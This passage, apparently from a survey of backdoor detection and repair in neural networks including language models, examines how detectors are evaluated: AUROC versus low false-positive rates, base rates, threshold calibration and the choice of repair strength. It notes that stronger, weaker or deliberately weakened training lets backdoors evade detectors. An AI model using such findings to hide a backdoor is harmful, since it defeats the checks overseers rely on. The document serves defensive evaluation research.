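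One study trained text classifiers on poisoned data at moderate, stronger and weaker intensities, then ran three backdoor detectors on them. One detector was a meta-classifier, which learns to recognize backdoored models from statistics of their weights. On a hate-speech dataset, its accuracy on backdoored models fell from 100% to 0% when the training intensity changed. The study compared 18 combinations of two datasets, three kinds of trigger and three detectors. In 12 of them, both stronger and weaker training made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did.

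The meta-classifier had been trained on models built with typical settings. Strong training moved the weights much further from their original values, so the statistics no longer resembled anything in its training set. Two other detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, try to reconstruct the trigger. Strong training hid backdoors better from DBS, while weak training hid them better from PICCOLO.

A detector that scored well on a benchmark could still do poorly on other models, even moderately trained ones. PICCOLO detected 81% of the backdoored sentiment classifiers in a TrojAI round, but almost none of the moderately trained film-review classifiers that Yan and colleagues built. Yan and colleagues used only one type of network, so the size of these effects in other networks is uncertain. TrojAI's analysts similarly found that detectors were fairly robust to the choice of network but very sensitive to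 learning rates, training length and the characteristics of the trigger.

The measured false-positive rate also depends on which clean models are tested. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) set its detection threshold at the highest score among clean models trained with one recipe. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the learning rate then scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. The original test set could not have revealed these errors because it contained no clean models trained at that rate. Adjusting for how far each model's weights had moved in training removed both errors.

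### Backdoors that work less reliably

TrojAI normally excluded models whose backdoors did not work well enough. Reese and colleagues later ran detectors on some of the excluded models from two rounds and got very different results.

In a question-answering round, the official backdoored models had to score above 0.75 on a measure of attack success. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. Replacing the official models with the rejected ones lowered the AUROC of the submitted detectors by a median of less than 0.05.

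In a round on larger language models, every trigger in an official model needed an ASR above 95%. The four detectors with a perfect AUROC on those models did worse on 12 models that didn't meet that standard, and at least one dropped to roughly the level of guessing. An AUROC based on 12 backdoored models and an equal number of clean models is imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.12 near 0.5, but a drop from 1.0 to about 0.5 is too large to be explained by chance.

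These models had weak backdoors by accident, but *Low-ASR Backdoors* found that detectors also tend to do worse on backdoors that an attacker has deliberately weakened.

### Reporting scores by difficulty

An evaluator has to choose a mix of models, and no test set comes close to covering every possibility. TrojAI's analysts estimated that the settings they examined for the February 2021 round allowed about 900 million models, of which they could analyze about 300. A single AUROC over such a sample depends heavily on which settings the evaluator included.

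Reporting a separate AUROC for each level of difficulty, with the number of models and the standard error, is more informative than reporting one AUROC for the whole population. The evaluator should group models by how they were built, using criteria such as the ASR, poisoning rate, trigger type, number of source classes and training recipe. The evaluator should fix these groups before running the detector, since grouping models by which ones the detector missed would make almost any detector look strong on the "easy" group.

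Every group should use the same clean models. The overall AUROC is then the weighted average in the formula above, and readers who expect a different mix of attacks can recalculate it with their own weights. The AUROC of the worst group matters as much as the average, because an attacker who knows the detector can choose the kind of backdoor it detects worst.

Splitting the models into smaller groups makes each score less precise. At an AUROC of 0.90, comparing 100 backdoored models with 100 clean ones gives a standard error of about 0.02. Splitting the backdoored models into five groups of 20, and comparing each group with all 100 clean models, raises the standard error to about 0.05. That is small enough to detect a fall from 0.90 to 0.60 on hard backdoors, but too large to rank two detectors that score 0.90 and 0.93.

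## Setting a threshold and counting false alarms on clean models

Deciding whether a downloaded model is backdoored requires a threshold on the detector's score, and AUROC does not provide one. It averages the true-positive rate (TPR) over every false-positive rate (FPR) from 0 to 100%, and most of that range is useless in practice because nobody would run a detector that flags half of all clean models.

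### An AUROC of 0.95 at a usable threshold

Suppose the scores of clean models follow a normal distribution, and the scores of backdoored models follow another with the same spread but a higher mean. If the means are d standard deviations apart, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to d = 2.33.

For an FPR of 1%, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above the clean mean. The backdoored models' mean score is at this threshold, so the detector catches half of them. For an FPR of 5%, the threshold drops to 1.64 standard deviations above the clean mean, and the TPR rises to Φ(2.33 − 1.64), or 75%.

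How far to trust an alarm also depends on the prevalence, the share of models that are backdoored among those the detector will meet. Suppose it screens 10,000 models, of which 1 in 100 has a backdoor:

| | At 1% FPR | At 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models flagged, of 100 | 50 | 75 |
| Clean models flagged, of 9,900 | 99 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 34% | 13% |
| Share of passed models with a backdoor | 0.5% | 0.3% |

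With p for the prevalence, the general formula is

share of alarms that are real = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

The same detector looks very different at other prevalences:

| Prevalence | Alarms that are real, at 1% FPR | At 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 94% |
| 10% | 85% | 63% |
| 1% | 34% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 1.5% |

Researchers often test on equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, which corresponds to the top row. Interpreting an alarm in the field as if it came from such a test set commits the base-rate fallacy. The true prevalence of backdoors among downloadable models is unknown, so a paper should report the TPR and FPR and let readers use their own estimate of p.

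Raising the threshold makes each alarm more likely to be correct, but the detector then catches fewer backdoored models. If 1% of models are backdoored, this detector would need an FPR of about 0.36% for half of its alarms to be correct, and it would then catch only 36% of the backdoored models.

### Equal AUROCs with different detection rates

The normal distribution was only an assumption, and real detectors with the same AUROC can do much better or worse at low FPRs. Here are two invented detectors that also have an AUROC of 0.95:

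- Detector A scores 90% of backdoored models above every clean model. The other 10% leave no trace, and their scores look just like those of clean models.
- Detector B scores every backdoored model above 90% of the clean models. But the remaining 10% of clean models look just like backdoored ones.

On a plot of TPR against FPR, A's curve jumps straight to 90% and then rises slowly to 100%. B's curve rises in a straight line from zero to 100% at an FPR of 10%.

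| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 90% | 90.5% | 91% |
| Normal scores | 0.95 | 50% | 75% | 85% |
| B | 0.95 | 10% | 50% | 100% |

A is far better for screening thousands of mostly clean models. B is better for someone who can investigate one clean model in ten and must not miss a backdoor.

Published results also show gaps like this. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports both AUROC and the TPR at 5% FPR for detectors of triggered inputs, and on one backdoored model three older methods were almost tied on AUROC:

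| Method | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| ONION | 0.897 | 51% |
| Likelihood | 0.893 | 64% |
| IMBERT | 0.892 | 27% |

The method with the highest AUROC did not catch the most triggered inputs, and IMBERT caught fewer than half as many as the likelihood method. Each setting had only 100 clean inputs, so the five or so highest-scoring ones determined the threshold, and the TPRs are rough estimates. At an FPR of 1%, a single clean input would have determined the threshold. For detectors that classify whole models, 100 clean models would be a large test set.

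### Fixed cut-offs

Some detectors come with a threshold built in. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a class with an abnormally small trigger patch, gives each class an anomaly index:

index = (median patch size − patch size of the class) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the sizes from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the sizes are normally distributed. Neural Cleanse flags the model if any class has an index above 2.

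Suppose the patches for ten classes cover 38, 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 74, 78, 80 and 85 pixels. The median is 71 and the MAD is 7, so the index of the smallest patch is 33 / 10.4 = 3.2, and the detector flags the model. It would have flagged the model if the smallest patch were anywhere below about 50 pixels.

A cut-off of 2 sounds strict, because only 2.3% of a normal distribution lies that far below the mean. But the detector makes this comparison once for every class. If the sizes were independent and normal, the chance of at least one false alarm on a clean model with K classes would be 1 − 0.977ᴷ. Yang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse at its default settings five times on each of ten clean models per dataset, which allows a comparison:

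| Dataset | Classes | FPR expected from the formula | FPR measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 21% | 28% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 63% | 38% |
| Tiny ImageNet (subset) | 40 | 60% | 90% |

The formula explains why false alarms are so common but predicts the individual rates badly. Patch sizes are not really normally distributed, and Yang and colleagues point out that a class with unusually distinctive features can look like an outlier even in a clean model. The same cut-off therefore gives a different FPR on each dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, Neural Cleanse caught all of the ordinary BadNets backdoors and named the right target class each time, which would look excellent if the 90% FPR were left out.

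Xu and colleagues got a similar rate on CIFAR-10 without trying to measure it. Neural Cleanse flagged 16 of their 50 clean twins (32%), although most of those twins contained ten poisoned images.

A fixed cut-off can also be much too high. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on models with a semantic backdoor, which a whole category of unrelated natural images triggers without any added pattern. One detector, DFTND, flags models that score above 100. The highest score on their CIFAR-10 models was 14.22, so DFTND flagged none of them, clean or backdoored, and its FPR and TPR were both 0%.

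BTI-DBF always names a target class, so it flags every model. To make it usable, Yang and colleagues added a threshold based on the share of the model's predictions that fall into the most common class. They tried flagging the model either when that share exceeded the level of random guessing or only when it reached 100%. Neither setting is useful for screening, because on CIFAR-10 the stricter rule cut the false positive rate from 100% to 60% but also lowered average detection over eight attacks from 56% to 31%.

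### Calibrating on reference models

A safer method is to run the detector on models known to be clean and set the threshold from their scores. If n clean models and the new one come from the same process, and the threshold is the kth highest of the n clean scores, a new clean model will exceed it with probability

expected FPR = k / (n + 1)

The diffusion-model paper calibrates its detector, UNMASK, this way on 50 clean prompts, with a target FPR of 5%. The threshold is the third-highest score, so the formula gives an expected FPR of 3/51, or 5.9%. On models without a backdoor, the measured FPR on new clean prompts was between 5.2% and 7.6%, close to the expected rate. A single calibration can be further off, because the true FPR varies between calibration sets of 50 prompts with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

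Calibrating a detector of backdoored models takes a trained clean model for every score, and clean models are harder to get than clean prompts. With ten clean models and the threshold at their highest score, the expected false positive rate is 1/11, or about 9%. Lowering it to 1% takes 99 clean models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* had only one clean model left over to set the threshold for Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of its three networks. On average, half of new clean models would exceed a threshold set that way.

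Berta and colleagues calibrate on backdoored models as well. In their scenario, a consumer-protection authority orders a model from a training service, specifying the data and the training recipe, and checks whether the service has planted a backdoor. The authority trains 14 clean and 14 backdoored models of its own. A suspect's score is its median distance from the clean ones, measured by how differently the models respond to the same images. The threshold is the one that maximizes Youden's J on the reference models:

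J = TPR − FPR

J is 1 for perfect separation and 0 for guessing. It gives a percentage point of TPR the same weight as a point of FPR, whatever the prevalence. For the detector with normally distributed scores and an AUROC of 0.95, the best J is 0.76, at a TPR of 88% and an FPR of 12%. If 1 model in 100 has a backdoor, only 7% of the alarms at that threshold come from backdoored models. Berta and colleagues note that an authority with other priorities could replace J with another criterion.

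J also doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed backdoors. On several sets of models their method had a J of 0.86, which means two mistakes per set of 14 clean and 14 backdoored models. The FPR is 14% if both were false alarms and zero if both were missed backdoors. That difference matters a great deal to an authority about to accuse a company of sabotage, so the two rates belong in the results next to J.

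### Tuning the threshold on the test set

A threshold chosen to give the best result on the test models will make any detector look better than it is. The size of this effect is easy to work out for a detector that outputs random numbers. With n clean and n backdoored models, the best J over all thresholds averages

(1/n) × [4ⁿ / (2 × C(2n, n)) − 1/2]

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. For n = 14 this is 0.20, equivalent to 60% accuracy, though the detector knows nothing. For n = 100 it is still 0.08.

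Berta and colleagues tested their own method fairly, classifying each model with a threshold set on the others. For a rival detector, SCALE-UP, they chose the threshold that maximized J on the same models they were scoring, then reported the best of several ways to combine its scores. The nine resulting J values on CIFAR-10 averaged 0.21. Random scores treated the same way would average almost exactly that, so there is little sign that SCALE-UP detected these backdoors. This procedure favored SCALE-UP, so it doesn't undermine their conclusion that their own method was better. Had they used it on their own method, readers could not have told how much of its J came from detecting backdoors.

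### When the training recipe changes

Calibration works only if the suspect model was trained by the same process as the reference models, and people who download a model rarely know how it was trained. The detector in the study of fine-tuned weights is an example. It compares a fine-tuned language model with a trusted reference and measures how strongly the change in the weights acts on each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. It then expresses each measurement in standard deviations from the values for clean fine-tunes, and the highest value is the model's score. The detector raised no false alarms within one training recipe, but in a later test it flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate.

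A model trained at a low learning rate moves less from its starting point. Its difference from the reference therefore consists mostly of the reference's changes, unlike the difference between two ordinary clean models. The paper gives this explanation for layers that an attacker has frozen, and it probably applies to low learning rates too.

Rescaling each model's weight changes to the size typical of clean models removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in the test. Rescaling lowered the score of one model, trained at twice the usual rate, from 23 times the threshold to 11 times.

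This is good evidence that the size of the weight changes caused those two false alarms. It is much weaker evidence that the corrected detector has a low FPR, because the six models differed from the calibration set in only one respect. A different dataset, optimizer or training length could shift the scores in ways that rescaling does not fix. The paper also cites a weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on 1.5-billion-parameter models to 0.65 on 7-billion-parameter models, and whose thresholds did not carry over between sizes.

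An evaluator can test for this by setting the threshold on one recipe and counting false alarms on clean models from several others. Pooling all the recipes before calibrating would give a more robust threshold, but the test would no longer show what happens when a supplier uses an unanticipated recipe.

### How little a small clean set can prove

Zero false alarms in a small test is compatible with a high FPR. The 3/n bound used earlier for attack success applies here too, but it is noticeably too high when n is only a few models. The exact version is

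upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean models tested, no alarms | 95% upper bound on the FPR |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The corrected weight detector raised no alarms on six clean models, but it could still flag more than a third of clean models in general. Before the correction, it raised two alarms in six, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from about 4% to 78%.

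A detector that catches every backdoor in a test and raises no alarms on ten clean models has a measured TPR of 100% and a measured FPR of 0%, but ten clean models are too few to measure the FPR precisely. If the true FPR were 26% and 1 in 100 models had a backdoor, only about 4% of the detector's alarms would be correct.

Running a detector repeatedly on the same models does little to improve the estimate of its false alarm rate. On Tiny ImageNet, Yang and colleagues ran the detector PT-RED 50 times without a false alarm, but on only ten models. If runs on the same model tend to agree, the upper bound on the false alarm rate is close to 26%, rather than the 6% that 50 independent models would give.

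### A better detection score with more false alarms

*LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) describes a detector that can leave a model unchanged. For each class, it trains a small add-on to the network, called a low-rank adapter, and measures how easily the model adapts toward that class. Adapting toward a backdoor's target class should be unusually easy. The detector runs this probe once with real clean images and once with images generated from the model itself. If both probes point to the same class, the method treats that class as the target and repairs the model.

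The detector flagged 12 of 48 clean models, or 25%. The rate was 41.7% on datasets with ten classes and 8.3% on those with 43 or 100. If its two probes picked classes at random, they would agree 10% of the time with ten classes and about 2% with 43 or 100. The observed rates are at least four times as high, so the probes must share some bias, and their agreement is weaker evidence of a backdoor than agreement between two independent tests.

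The probes agreed on 69.7% of 89 backdoored models, nearly always on the right class. Those models had 20% of their training data poisoned, a high rate. With 1% poisoned, the probes agreed on 46% of backdoored CIFAR-10 models, hardly more often than on clean models with ten classes. Agreement would then be almost useless for telling whether a model has a backdoor.

When the probes disagree on a backdoored model, the method widens the search to several candidate classes and tries to repair those. In the test on clean models, however, Arazzi and Nocera count disagreement as a correct decision to leave the model alone. A user who doesn't know which models are backdoored has to apply the same rule to all of them. If the rule is to leave a model alone when the probes disagree, the TPR is about 70% and the FPR 25%, and at a prevalence of 1% fewer than 3% of alarms are real. If the rule is to repair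 the model, clean models on which the probes disagree get repaired too.

Reading the adapter at the network's final layer, as well as the layer before it, raised the share of backdoored models whose target class was identified from 86.7% to 90.9%. On a set of clean models, it also raised the rate of confident false alarms from zero to about two thirds. Tests on backdoored models alone would have made the change look like an improvement. The original version remained the default.

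### The price of a false alarm

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the owner does next. If the owner repairs the model, the harm is the accuracy that a clean model loses in the repair. The 12 clean models that Arazzi and Nocera's method flagged lost an average of 2.7 points, and none lost more than 4.7. The losses are small partly because the method rejects any repaired version that loses more than 5 points. Averaged over all 48 clean models, the loss is about 0.7 points.

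In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse falsely flagged 13 clean twins across the five attacks with well-trained models. Repairing them caused a similar average loss, 2.9 points.

Arazzi and Nocera compared their result with repairing every clean model unconditionally. NAD and I-BAU lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 models by 20 to 31 points on average, and one model's accuracy ended below 10%. Xu and colleagues measured far smaller drops on clean twins, 0.33 points for NAD and 5.70 for I-BAU. With losses as large as Arazzi and Nocera's, the 5-point limit can't have applied to NAD and I-BAU in their comparison, so it favors the new method. The larger losses are better evidence of how badly these repairs can go at poor settings than of how much accuracy they normally lose.

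The expected-cost formula from the section on clean inputs shows what repairing everything would mean at a low prevalence. With I-BAU's costs from Xu and colleagues, 5.70 points on a clean model and 3.85 on a backdoored one, and p = 0.01, the average loss is

0.99 × 5.70 + 0.01 × 3.85 = 5.68 points

Nearly all of it comes from clean models. The 3.85 points that a standard benchmark would report contribute less than 0.04.

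A detector can reduce this cost by limiting repair to flagged models. Each term then gets multiplied by the chance of an alarm:

expected cost = (1 − p) × FPR × cost on a clean model + p × TPR × cost on a backdoored model

Suppose the owner of 10,000 models uses the detector with normal scores and an AUROC of 0.95, 100 of the models have backdoors, and I-BAU removes every backdoor it is applied to, as it did in all eleven of the BadNets models that Xu and colleagues repaired:

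| Policy | Average accuracy lost per model | Backdoored models left |
|---|---|---|
| Repair nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Repair if flagged, 1% FPR | 0.08 points | 50 |
| Repair if flagged, 5% FPR | 0.31 | 25 |
| Repair if flagged, 12% FPR (best J) | 0.72 | 12 |
| Repair everything | 5.68 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold to raise the FPR from 1% to 5% catches 25 more backdoors and adds 396 false alarms, or about 16 for each extra backdoor. The lower threshold is therefore worth using only if missing a backdoor is at least about 16 times as bad as a false alarm. This is easier to accept when a false alarm lowers accuracy by a few points than when it leads to discarding an expensive model or publicly accusing its supplier.

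Fine-tuning every model could make the detector unnecessary, but only if it removes the backdoors. By the same formula, it would lose only 0.14 points on average, less than half the loss from applying I-BAU to models flagged by a detector at 5% FPR. Fine-tuning removed all eleven BadNets backdoors, but on four other attacks, including Blended, Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD succeeded in just 1 of 69 attempts in total.

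Some detectors also let an owner check an alarm before acting on it. The weight-based method identifies a likely piece of the trigger phrase, so the owner can try phrases containing it and see whether the model misbehaves. If it does, the alarm is almost certainly real, but a failed test is less informative because the model may still have a backdoor whose trigger the method misidentified.

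## Choosing the repair setting and reporting the results

A published table usually gives one ASR and one clean accuracy for each repair, but both depend on the repair's strength, which someone has to choose. Fine-tuning can run for one epoch or a hundred, fine-pruning can delete 10% of the neurons or 95%, and ANP deletes more or fewer neurons depending on a threshold. Stronger settings usually remove more of the backdoor but also reduce clean accuracy more. The full result is therefore a curve of ASR against clean accuracy, and the table shows only one point on it.

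Xu and colleagues ran enough versions of fine-tuning on a backdoored Qwen2.5-7B to show part of such a curve. The learning rate sets the strength here, and the MMLU score stands in for clean accuracy:

| Learning rate | Runs | ASR left | MMLU points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 3 | 14–64% | 3.2–7.9 |
| 0.00003 | 2 | 0–10% | 5.9–8.0 |
| 0.00004 | 4 | 0% | 5.4–10.1 |
| 0.00005 | 4 | 0% | 8.0–11.9 |

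From these 13 runs, a paper could report that fine-tuning lowers accuracy by 3 points or by 12, and that it removes the backdoor completely or leaves most of it working. Runs at the same learning rate differ by up to 4.7 points, so the curve needs several runs at each learning rate.

In 2020, Pang, Zhang and colleagues made a similar complaint about attacks in *TROJANZOO*. Most studies described an attack by one ASR and one drop in clean accuracy, which doesn't show how well the attack can trade one for the other. For repairs, the curve also shows which comparisons are fair. One repair is better than another if it keeps more accuracy at every ASR, but if their curves cross, either can look better depending on which points the paper reports.

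### Who chooses the strength

Someone repairing a downloaded model has some clean data but no triggered test set, because they don't know the trigger. They can measure how much accuracy the model loses at each setting, but not how much of the backdoor remains. Researchers who planted the backdoor themselves can measure both, so they can easily choose a setting that no real defender could have identified.

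For example, among the ANP thresholds that reduce the model's accuracy by less than 10% of its original value (about 9 points for a model at 93%), BackdoorBench keeps the one with the lowest test-set ASR, as described in the section on clean inputs. Xu and colleagues instead tried pruning as much as the same limit allows, without looking at the ASR.

| | Lowest test-set ASR | Most pruning within the limit |
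|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost by clean twins, BadNets | 2.49 points | 6.44 points |
| Accuracy lost by clean twins, WaNet | 1.78 points | 6.79 points |
| Backdoors removed, BadNets | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Backdoors removed, WaNet | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

On backdoored models, the two rules gave the same threshold in 97 of 110 runs, so access to the trigger hardly affected the result. On clean twins, they did so in only 35 of 110, because the lowest ASR often occurs by chance at a setting that prunes very little. BackdoorBench's rule therefore makes ANP look much less damaging to clean models than it would be for someone who had to choose the threshold without the trigger.

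The defender's rule has its own weakness, because the result depends heavily on the accuracy limit. In a separate implementation of ANP, Xu and colleagues let accuracy on the defender's own data fall by at most two points. Accuracy fell by 2.00 points on average, but the repair removed only 3 of 14 backdoors. When they pruned a fixed 20% of neurons instead, the repair removed 5 of 8 backdoors, but it lowered accuracy by 7.67 points and ruined two of the models.

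Access to the trigger can also influence a result less visibly, while researchers are getting a method to work. Xu and colleagues' first version of NAD removed none of 14 backdoors. They found that its fine-tuned teacher still had the backdoor, so they raised the teacher's learning rate, and NAD then removed 13 of 14. The correction was reasonable, but a defender without the trigger would have had little reason to make it.

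Abad and colleagues found that most papers set defense parameters by experiment and give no clear strategy for choosing them in an unfamiliar situation. They recommend putting the same effort into tuning every defense in a comparison. If researchers tune their own method and run the others at default settings, some of their method's lead may come from the tuning.

### Choosing the point with the best DER

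Researchers can also choose the setting with the highest DER. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* does this for detectors of triggered inputs, in order to compare them with repairs. Rejecting a triggered input lowers the ASR, and rejecting a clean input that the model would have classified correctly lowers the accuracy. If the attack and the model both work almost perfectly, then

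DER ≈ (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2

The threshold with the best DER is then the one with the highest Youden's J, which is TPR minus FPR. Finding it requires triggered inputs, which a user doesn't have. The paper acknowledges that a user would need another method, such as setting the FPR to 5% on trusted data.

With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the paper's best method for judging inputs one at a time has an average DER of 0.63, against 0.59 for the best competing defense. Both scores are weaker than they look, because doing nothing scores 0.5. A DER of 0.63 means that the percentage of triggered inputs caught is 26 points higher than the percentage of clean inputs rejected, for example 36% against 10%. For a DER of 0.59, the gap is 18 points. The detectors may be somewhat better than this suggests, because many attacks barely work at such a low poisoning rate, which limits the DER.

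Choosing the threshold with the best DER also guarantees a detector a score of at least 0.5, because at one of the available thresholds the detector rejects nothing. Two older detectors, STRIP and TeCO, score exactly 0.500 against WaNet on CIFAR-10, presumably because no threshold was better than leaving the detector off. The repairs in the comparison had no such guarantee, and ABL scored 0.124 against the Trojan attack. The new method's lead at higher poisoning rates is probably too large to come from this advantage alone. At 5%, its three variants average between 0.89 and 0.93 over all datasets, while the best competitor, STRIP, averages 0.83 with its threshold chosen the same way.

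### How much clean data the defender has

The amount of clean data can matter as much as the strength. Xu and colleagues varied it while keeping everything else about two repairs fixed. They measured the accuracy lost on clean CIFAR-10 models and counted how many backdoors the same repair removed from poisoned ones:

| Clean images | Fine-pruning: accuracy lost | Backdoors removed | Fine-tuning: accuracy lost | Backdoors removed |
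|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (1%) | 3.79 points | 9 of 10 | 0.28 points | 0 of 10 |
| 2,500 (5%) | 2.17 | 9 of 9 | 0.97 | 1 of 10 |
| 5,000 (10%) | 1.72 | 9 of 9 | 1.06 | 1 of 10 |
| 10,000 (20%) | 1.21 | 10 of 10 | 0.72 | 6 of 10 |
| 50,000 (100%) | 0.28 | 9 of 9 | −0.08 | 10 of 10 |

Fine-pruning removed nearly every backdoor regardless of the amount of clean data, but its accuracy loss fell from 3.79 points to 0.28 as the amount of data increased. This spread covers almost the whole range of accuracy losses, 0.2 to 3.6 points, reported in five defense papers that Xu and colleagues checked. Researchers could therefore make fine-pruning's accuracy loss look large or negligible just by changing the amount of clean data. The last row is also unrealistic, since a defender with 50,000 clean images could train a new model.

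Fine-tuning follows a different pattern because the number of epochs was fixed, so more images also meant more training steps. With 500 images, it barely reduced accuracy but left the backdoor intact. Judged by accuracy alone, it would look like the least damaging repair in the table.

The pattern may not hold for language models. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a clean 7-billion-parameter model on between 250 and 4,000 examples, its MMLU score fell by 7.5 to 14.4 points, with no clear trend across dataset sizes. But they ran each dataset size only once, and some of the training runs on the matching backdoored model were unstable, so these results can't rule out a trend.

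The source of the defender's clean data also affects the results. Because of a bug in an early version of their code, Xu and colleagues gave the defender exactly the images that the attacker had poisoned, with the correct labels restored. This set is ideal for unlearning a backdoor, but a real defender would almost never have it. After they drew the defender's images independently, the number of successful repairs in their main CIFAR-10 experiment fell from 47 of 48 to 37 of 48. For one form of fine-pruning, the number fell from 18 of 32 to none.

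### Fixing a limit in advance

A fairer rule is to take the most accurate setting with an ASR of at most 10%, as Song and colleagues did in their class-wise comparison. They fixed this limit and the seven to nine candidate settings for each method beforehand. If no setting meets the limit, they report "NQ" ("not qualified") instead of a number.

This rule prevents a repair from ranking well if it badly damages the model or leaves the backdoor in place. It also reveals failures that a composite score would obscure. On the main networks, neither fine-tuning nor NAD had a qualifying setting against the Input-Aware attack on any of the three datasets. On CIFAR-100 with a different network, VGG19-BN, both qualified and I-BAU did not.

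Under this rule, accuracy is a better basis for comparison than ASR, because the most accurate qualifying setting is often a light one that only just meets the ASR limit. For example, fine-tuning has an ASR of 9.83% against WaNet on CIFAR-10, which reflects the 10% limit more than the lowest ASR fine-tuning can reach.

A missing result can also improve an average. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning changed accuracy by −0.58 points against BadNets and +1.98 against WaNet, an average gain of 0.70. ANP gained an average of 0.17 points across all three attacks. Fine-tuning looks better only because its average leaves out Input-Aware, the attack it failed against.

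The same thing can happen within a single attack, because Song and colleagues average only the runs that qualified. NAD met the limit against WaNet on CIFAR-100 in one of three runs, so its result comes from that run alone. The number of qualifying runs should therefore appear next to each average.

The rule is still unrealistic because checking the limit requires the trigger. Song and colleagues choose the setting using the ASR on triggered test images, then report the result on the same images. Choosing on one half of the images and reporting on the other would remove the small bias from reusing them, but the defender would still need the trigger. The result is best read as what a repair can achieve when someone chooses its strength well.

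A defender could plant their own backdoors in similar models and choose the repair strength that removes them, but that setting may not work on the attacker's model. Fine-tuning removed all 11 BadNets backdoors that Xu and colleagues planted with BackdoorBench. In their own code, which used a slightly different network and half the poisoning rate, the same fine-tuning settings removed only 1 of 8.

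Choosing the repair setting by a limit on accuracy loss requires only clean data. A paper can report the ASR at that setting and also the accuracy at a setting chosen to reach a fixed ASR, which requires the trigger. A large difference between the results at the two settings suggests that the repair works well only for someone who already knows the trigger.

### The average attack and the worst one

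Defense papers usually test several attacks and average the results. These are DERs from the functional-attribution paper for seven attacks on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the data poisoned:

| Defense | Average DER | Lowest DER | Attack with the lowest DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional attribution, concordance variant | 0.938 | 0.864 | SSBA |
| ANP | 0.931 | 0.902 | WaNet |
| I-BAU | 0.879 | 0.698 | LF |
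| STRIP | 0.780 | 0.500 | WaNet |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.568 | 0.500 | five attacks |
| ABL | 0.551 | 0.124 | Trojan |

The first two defenses change places if we rank by the worst attack instead of the average. Neural Cleanse and ABL have similar averages but fail in different ways. Neural Cleanse scores exactly 0.500 on five of the seven attacks, most likely because it didn't flag those models and left them unchanged. ABL's score of 0.124 means that it lowered accuracy by 75 points more than it lowered ASR. An owner might accept a defense that sometimes does nothing but reject one that sometimes ruins the model.

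As with detectors, the worst result matters most when the attacker knows the defense and can choose an attack accordingly. But the lowest score can only fall as researchers add attacks, so it should be compared only between defenses tested on the same attacks. It is also sensitive to chance. Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times and found that the ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defenses, though clean accuracy was mostly stable. An unusually bad result from one model may therefore be weak evidence about the attack.

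Testing a defense only against sophisticated attacks can miss its worst case, which may be a simple attack. In experiments by Abad and colleagues on CIFAR-100, the compatibility clustering defense left BadNets, the simplest attack they tried, with an average ASR of 93.8%.

### One set of results, written up twice

Suppose a team has a new repair with three strengths and tests it on four CIFAR-10 models. Each starts with 93% clean accuracy and an ASR of 98%. The team also repairs a clean twin. Each cell gives the ASR left and the points of accuracy lost:

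| Model | Light | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2%, 0.2 | 1%, 1.5 | 1%, 6.0 |
| WaNet | 12%, 0.1 | 2%, 1.4 | 1%, 6.0 |
| Blended | 70%, 0.4 | 30%, 2.0 | 6%, 7.0 |
| Input-Aware | 85%, 0.3 | 60%, 1.8 | 35%, 6.5 |
| Clean twin | accuracy only: 0.1 | 1.7 | 6.5 |

A flattering summary could read:

Across three standard attacks, the repair cuts the average ASR from 98% to 3.3% and lowers clean accuracy by only 2.9 points. Its average DER is 0.96.

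The reported numbers are all correct, but the team picked the strength with the best DER for each attack (light for BadNets, medium for WaNet and strong for Blended) and left out Input-Aware. With Input-Aware included, the average ASR would be 11.3%. A defender who doesn't know the attack would have to use one strength for all four. At the medium setting, that would give an average ASR of 23.3%.

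A full summary takes more space:

We used the strongest setting that lowered accuracy on held-out clean images by at most 3 points, which was medium for every model. The ASR fell from 98% to 1% for BadNets, 2% for WaNet, 30% for Blended and 60% for Input-Aware. Accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.0 points on these models and by 1.7 points on a clean twin. When we instead used the trigger to find the most accurate setting with an ASR of at most 10%, Blended required the strong setting, which lowered accuracy by 7.0 points, and no setting qualified for Input-Aware. We trained one model per attack, so we can't tell how much results vary between models trained with the same attack.

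After reading the full version, someone worried about small patches might still use the repair, while someone worried about Input-Aware would look for a different one. Both would find the flattering version equally encouraging.

### What to report

Papers often omit two of the items in the table below, running time and adaptive attackers, who know the defense and design the attack to evade it. Abad and colleagues found that only about 5% of the papers they surveyed report running time, and several defenses in their own experiments failed to finish within ten hours. About 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker.

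| | For a repair | For a detector |
|---|---|---|
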